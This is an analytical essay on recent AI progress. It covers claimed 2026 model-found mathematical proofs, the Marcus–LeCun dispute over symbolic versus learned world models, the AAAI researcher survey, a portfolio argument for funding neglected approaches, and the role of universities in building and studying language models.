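The mathematical results of late 2026 are a harder test because no one had solved the problems before. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released a large set of results from an "internal frontier model". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, with 63% solved in full and another 27% solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean.

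Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected the next day that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its method. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go and passed it to Lean, or went back and forth with the checker. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers. He also complained that nobody knew the failure rate. Leech and colleagues soon estimated that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which means it made some progress on 9% and fully solved about 6%. Marcus's other questions remained open. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, with compressed summaries of the model's attempts.

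The local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus and for how long. OpenAI obtained its model's proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The proof covers every dimension, and its key element is an auxiliary equation the model constructed. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

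On 2 December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every bounded linear operator, roughly a well-behaved rule for moving points around in a space with infinitely many directions, must map some smaller closed part of that space into itself. An internal Claude model found an operator that does this for no part except the single point at zero. The argument is five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and the Lean version passed three checking programs.

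In both cases, Lean's only known contribution was checking. A checker can reject a faulty proof, but it does not propose a new equation or an unfamiliar operator. The dates do not rule out a larger role, because a model could have tested partial ideas in Lean before it produced the finished argument. The dates also do not show how much Lean-checked proofs shaped the model's training, where a large symbolic contribution is most likely. Even if that contribution was large, the network would have learned to find proofs from a checker's results, without anyone building mathematical knowledge into its design.

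The line between neural and symbolic work has also blurred, because LLMs now write symbolic text. In September, Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. That required the model to use variables correctly throughout, with Lean catching its mistakes.

Symbolic search can still make discoveries of its own at low cost. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 program with no neural network that searches for the rules behind coloured-grid puzzles. It solved 13% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it reached 32% on the contest leaderboard,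 better than either alone. Those scores are modest, but a student could do this kind of work on a laptop.

### Marcus's reply and the answer to it

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons not to generalise from it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and the 250,000-page proof had yielded no new technique that Marcus had heard of. It also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years writing, and medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus compared the event to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov,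 which did not lead to much outside chess.

Some of these points became weaker within two weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The invariant subspace paper was short from the start, and its central idea came from a model. Marcus was probably right that Claude could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, but human guidance is clearly not necessary for every major result.

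The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already answered the same charge about usefulness when others made it against OpenAI's October results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical application but expected people who understood the new ideas to find some.

The best answer to Marcus concerns the argument he drew from his own experiment, that networks without built-in variables fail to extend a rule to every case. Claude models now produce proofs that cover every case. Leech and colleagues found that only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, and most of the rest proved or disproved a general statement. The same models also write software and ordinary prose, whereas Deep Blue's engineers wrote its chess knowledge by hand for one game.

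This is compatible with part of Marcus's position, since he allowed in 2020 that a neural network might itself carry out symbol manipulation. If LLMs have learned to do so, he was right that intelligence needs operations over variables, but wrong to doubt that training on ever more text and feedback could produce them. His point about checking holds up better. The strongest results all come from a field where a computer can check the answers, and they do not show how well LLMs will do where it cannot.

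### Where Marcus and LeCun disagree

Marcus and LeCun both want machines with an internal model of the world, but they disagree about what that model should consist of. Suppose a robot sees someone put a cup in a box and carry the box next door. Marcus would have the system keep a record for each object, "cup: in box" and "box: next room", and apply a rule that whatever is in a container moves with it. The same rule would work immediately for a coin in a purse. LeCun would have a neural network learn from video, without anyone writing down the objects or the rule. The network would represent the scene as a list of numbers in which the cup's position changes with the box's, and the system would plan by searching through predicted changes in those numbers.

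LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to Scientific American. The difficulty is presumably that networks learn through small adjustments, which symbols do not allow. A system cannot make the word "cup" slightly more like "plate" in the way it can move a gripper slightly to the left. Developers can get around this with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model whenever a checker accepts its answer, but LeCun wants to use reinforcement learning as little as possible.

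Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, told *Nature* that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake", according to Scientific American. His reason is that general methods that use more compute have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Marcus had responded to this argument in 2020, saying that Sutton's examples came from closed tasks such as games and speech recognition. The proofs of 2026 weaken that response because research mathematics is much less closed than Go, although answers in mathematics are still unusually easy to check.

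Marcus in turn doubts that training on video would fix the problems with LLMs. When LeCun was training networks to predict the next frame of a video, Marcus objected that they would still need a lot of data and still lack explicit variables. He later pointed out that blind children develop rich internal models of the world and learn to talk about it. This counts against LeCun's comparison between chatbots and toddlers, which relies heavily on what a child takes in by sight, though blind children still learn a great deal through touch and movement.

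## Should universities back neglected approaches, or would leaving language models cede the frontier?

LeCun and Marcus each argue for their own approach, but the panel behind *Future of AI Research*, a report AAAI (2025) published in March, did not favour a single one. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, chose the panel's 24 experienced researchers, who covered 17 topics from reasoning and robotics to geopolitics. AAAI also surveyed its community, and of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

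The panel's chapter on reasoning credits LLMs with "surprising abilities" but notes that nothing guarantees that their conclusions are correct. It recommends more work on combining machine learning with formal reasoning, which does provide guarantees. The chapter on embodied AI, meaning systems with a physical body, argues that a machine cannot learn how to act from text or video alone, because it has to try things and see what happens. This challenges LeCun's comparison with a child watching the world, though V-JEPA 2 also needed some robot data before it could plan. Neither chapter rules out using LLMs. The first discusses how to integrate them with symbolic methods, and the second mentions good work on using them to write plans for robots.

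### What the survey measured

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of survey respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Over 60% thought human-like reasoning would need a system that was at least half symbolic. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% considered neural networks alone insufficient for AGI, but it doesn't give the number who answered.

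Respondents chose which topics to answer, so these percentages come from groups smaller than the full 475. Slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. Of those, 61.8% put the symbolic share at half or more, which is about 160 people, or a third of everyone surveyed. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presents the 76% as a share of all 475, but if between 31% and 55% of respondents answered the AGI questions, the figure represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

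The respondents who answered on reasoning were probably not typical, since 79% of them called the topic relevant to their own research. AAAI warns of this kind of self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI. The question about symbols is also hard to interpret, because nobody can say what percentage of a system is symbolic when an LLM writes a proof and Lean checks it. Only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

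The survey question about AGI concerned "current AI approaches", which is broader than LLMs. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced the phrase with "large language models", and Fortune (2025) wrote that most academics in the field appeared to back LeCun. At most, respondents backed his weaker claim that scaling alone won't be enough. A researcher who expects human-level AI from an LLM with better memory and new training methods could also have answered "unlikely", so doubting that scaling is enough is not a reason to abandon LLMs. RTInsights reports that most respondents also preferred systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over a race for AGI, so LeCun's advice to people "interested in human-level AI" may not apply to much of their work.

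The survey is also old for this field. People answered it before LLMs reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and well before the proofs of 2026. Henry Kautz, who chaired the panel's chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems and that perception runs "about a year or two behind". A new survey might well find fewer sceptics. But the proofs don't show that the 76% were wrong, because companies changed their training methods as well as the scale.

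### Has AI research become narrower?

Concern that AI research is narrowing predates ChatGPT. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger and colleagues (2020) measured the range of topics in AI preprints, which are papers posted online before publication. The range grew while deep learning was spreading, then stopped growing and perhaps began to shrink. Companies concentrated on a narrower set of techniques than universities did, mostly for language, vision and information retrieval. Research at elite American universities that worked closely with companies was also comparatively narrow, so the team suggested that smaller institutions may be helping to keep the field diverse.

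That study ends before the boom in LLMs, but a newer count shows growth in at least one alternative. Jones, in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence*, reports that papers on neurosymbolic AI rose from fewer than 10 a year to more than 200 within about five years. Marcus's approach is therefore less neglected than it was when he appealed to funders in 2020. However, the whole field grew quickly over the same years and publishes tens of thousands of papers annually, so 200 is still a very small share, and growth in one topic doesn't show whether the overall range of research has widened.

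Researchers see pressure towards fashionable subjects. In the AAAI survey, 90% of those who answered on public perceptions said that the gap between perception and reality was hindering research, and 74% of that group said hype was driving its direction. Funding may add to the pressure. In a discussion reported on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called current practice too conservative and said that multidisciplinary proposals struggle to get money. These are opinions, though they come from people who apply for research grants.

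### Six candidates for the next paradigm

A task force of the same consortium tried to say what else researchers might work on. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, consulted AAAI fellows and other researchers and described six paradigms, which they called "possible, but not necessarily likely":

- Neurosymbolic AI is the approach Marcus favours. Nobody has found a general way to translate between a network's numbers and readable symbols.
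- Neuromorphic AI runs on chips whose physical structure imitates neurons. The chips save power, but the same calculation can give different results on different machines.
- Embodied AI learns by acting in the physical world, or in a realistic simulation of it. Robots break, learn slowly and often fail to transfer what they learned in simulation.
- Multi-agent AI divides a task among specialised systems, which need ways to communicate and resolve conflicts.
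- Human-centred AI would build an understanding of people into a system from the start, so that it works with them and does not replace them.
- Quantum AI would use quantum computers for reasoning, modelling and optimisation.

Not every approach on the paper's list would replace LLMs. Its multi-agent example is a team of a planner, a coder and a critic, and in 2026 companies build such teams out of LLMs. That approach has become part of the dominant paradigm within about a year. Neuromorphic chips are much further from what the large laboratories do, and a student who chose them would face less competition but also have fewer shared tools and tests.

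Jensen and colleagues base their case for all six on history. Symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each dominated AI for a time, and later paradigms built on and replaced them. The US federal government funded work on the alternatives long before anyone knew which would succeed. Neural networks are an example. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom.

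This history is a good reason to expect that some future advance will come from outside LLMs, but it doesn't show which approach will produce it or when. Most neglected ideas stay neglected because they don't work, and historians of science seldom write about them. The task force also has an interest in the conclusion, since most members work at universities that depend on federal grants. Panellists who later discussed the paper agreed that universities and government programmes must have a central role in risky, long-term research (summarised in Computing Community Consortium, 2025).

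### The portfolio argument

A funder can accept that each neglected idea will probably fail and still want to support some of them. The following numbers are invented to illustrate why. Suppose that 1,000 teams are trying to reach a goal with LLMs, that each has a 1% chance, and that their attempts are independent. After n attempts with chance p each, one more raises the overall chance of success by

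p × (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1,000 teams work on LLMs, each with an independent 1% chance of success, one more team adds only 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000004 to the chance that at least one succeeds, because one of the first 1,000 almost certainly will. If ten teams pursue a different goal by a neglected approach, each with only a 0.1% chance, an eleventh adds 0.001 × 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, over 2,000 times as much.

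The comparison assumes that the two approaches have different goals. If both aim at human-level AI and success by either is enough, the neglected team matters only when all the LLM teams fail. That almost never happens if the attempts are independent, and another LLM team is the better choice. The result changes again if the LLM attempts can all fail for a shared reason, such as the limit LeCun describes. The table shows the gain from adding one team at different probabilities that LLMs are a dead end, with the other numbers as before.

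| Chance that LLMs are a dead end | One more LLM team adds | One more neglected team adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0000004 | 0.00000004 |
| 1% | 0.0000004 | 0.00001 |
| 50% | 0.0000002 | 0.0005 |

On these numbers, a 1% chance that LeCun is right makes the neglected team over 20 times as valuable. To fund an alternative to LLMs, a university therefore only has to think that his claim about them might be right and that the alternative doesn't share the same flaw.

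The model assumes a single prize, but LLM research has many. One team can make models cheaper while another finds out why they produce made-up facts, and neither result depends on reaching human-level AI. The model also leaves out how attempts build on one another. The thousandth LLM team can use the software, data and mistakes of the other 999, so it may have a better chance of success than the first team had. Research on a young approach also builds on earlier work, as when Gao and Xu improved LeWorldModel within months. Ten teams may therefore achieve more by working on one alternative than by each pursuing a different one.

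In the illustration, a student who joins the neglected approach has a 99.9% chance of not reaching the goal. A funder with many projects can accept those odds, but the student has only one doctorate and will need some publishable results along the way.

### What academics have added to LLMs

The critics' most direct answer to LeCun is that academics have repeatedly contributed to language models. A transformer compares each token with others in the text, so a passage of 10,000 tokens can require 100 million scores for each of the network's many attention heads, the parts that make these comparisons. Ordinary programs wrote all the scores to the GPU's main memory and read them back. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which computes the scores in small blocks in the chip's faster memory and never stores the full table. It produces the same result,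 but made training GPT-2 up to three times faster. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, later adopted the method.

A year later another Stanford team, led by Rafael Rafailov, simplified the way developers train models on human preferences. The usual method trained a second network to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores. The team's method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no scoring network. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Meta used DPO for Llama 3.

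In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, at Stanford and elsewhere, produced the reasoning model s1 by fine-tuning an existing model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours. When the model was about to end its reasoning, their program could add the word "Wait" to make it continue. This raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 50% to 57%. The result fits the Computing Community Consortium's view that academia still produces unexpected breakthroughs, sometimes with leaner teams than industry.

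These cases show that academics can contribute to LLMs, but not that they can train frontier models, since none of the three teams tried to. The s1 team started from a model by Alibaba, a Chinese company, and took its worked solutions from a Google model. The project was cheap because both companies had already paid to develop those models.

### Studying systems that others build

More than a billion people now use AI systems, most of which are built by a few companies, and someone outside those companies has to test them. According to AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety, academia has "a natural role" in this testing because it owes no duty to shareholders. The chapter leaves open whether academics need much larger compute budgets for this, and whether partnerships with companies would create too great a conflict of interest.

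Outsiders can do some of this work without access to the model. When OpenAI released its mathematical results in October 2026 without giving a failure rate, Leech and colleagues estimated one. But a researcher may have to examine a model's parameters to find out why it gives a false answer, and its training data to find out whether it had seen a test question before. Developers of closed models release neither, and open-weight models usually come without the data.

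Falling prices help academics with experiments that only require running a model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an experiment that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two, using a model of the same ability. Training frontier models remains out of academics' reach, and the newest abilities stay expensive to study, because companies spend the savings on larger and better models.

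### Would universities cede the frontier?

Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* goes further, arguing that universities should help build large models. It calls their lack of compute, data and engineers a "market failure", because students can't learn to develop such models without working in large teams. It also argues that universities and non-profits are well placed to work openly. If they withdraw, the only options are closed models and the open-weight models that companies decide to release, the best of which now come from China. Academics who rely on those releases would have little recourse if the companies stopped.

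One reply is that universities can't cede a frontier they don't hold. But they can build large models when a government provides the machine. In September 2025 ETH Zurich, where LeCun later told academics not to work on LLMs, released Apertus together with EPFL, its sister university in Lausanne, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the developers published the training code and the means to reproduce the data. The rule of thumb for compute gives

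6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

about an eighth of the typical company model that LeCun described. Apertus was not a frontier model, but researchers can examine how it came to be as well as what it does. For many scientific questions that matters more than a higher score.

LeCun's supporters can also answer that he doesn't need every academic to leave LLMs. In the portfolio illustration, if LLMs are not a dead end, moving 100 of the 1,000 LLM teams elsewhere would lower the chance of success with LLMs only from 99.996% to 99.988%. A shift of that size would leave plenty of people to test and improve LLMs, but the general departure LeCun calls for in the Zurich version of his advice would not.

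LeCun wants open models to survive, and he supports Tapestry, a project for a shared open foundation model that no single company would control. He may regard it as public infrastructure, useful now whether or not it leads to human-level AI, which would fit his 2024 advice. His support is harder to reconcile with what he said in Zurich, because if such a model is an LLM, people outside the large companies will have to train, test and repair it, and universities are an obvious place to find them.
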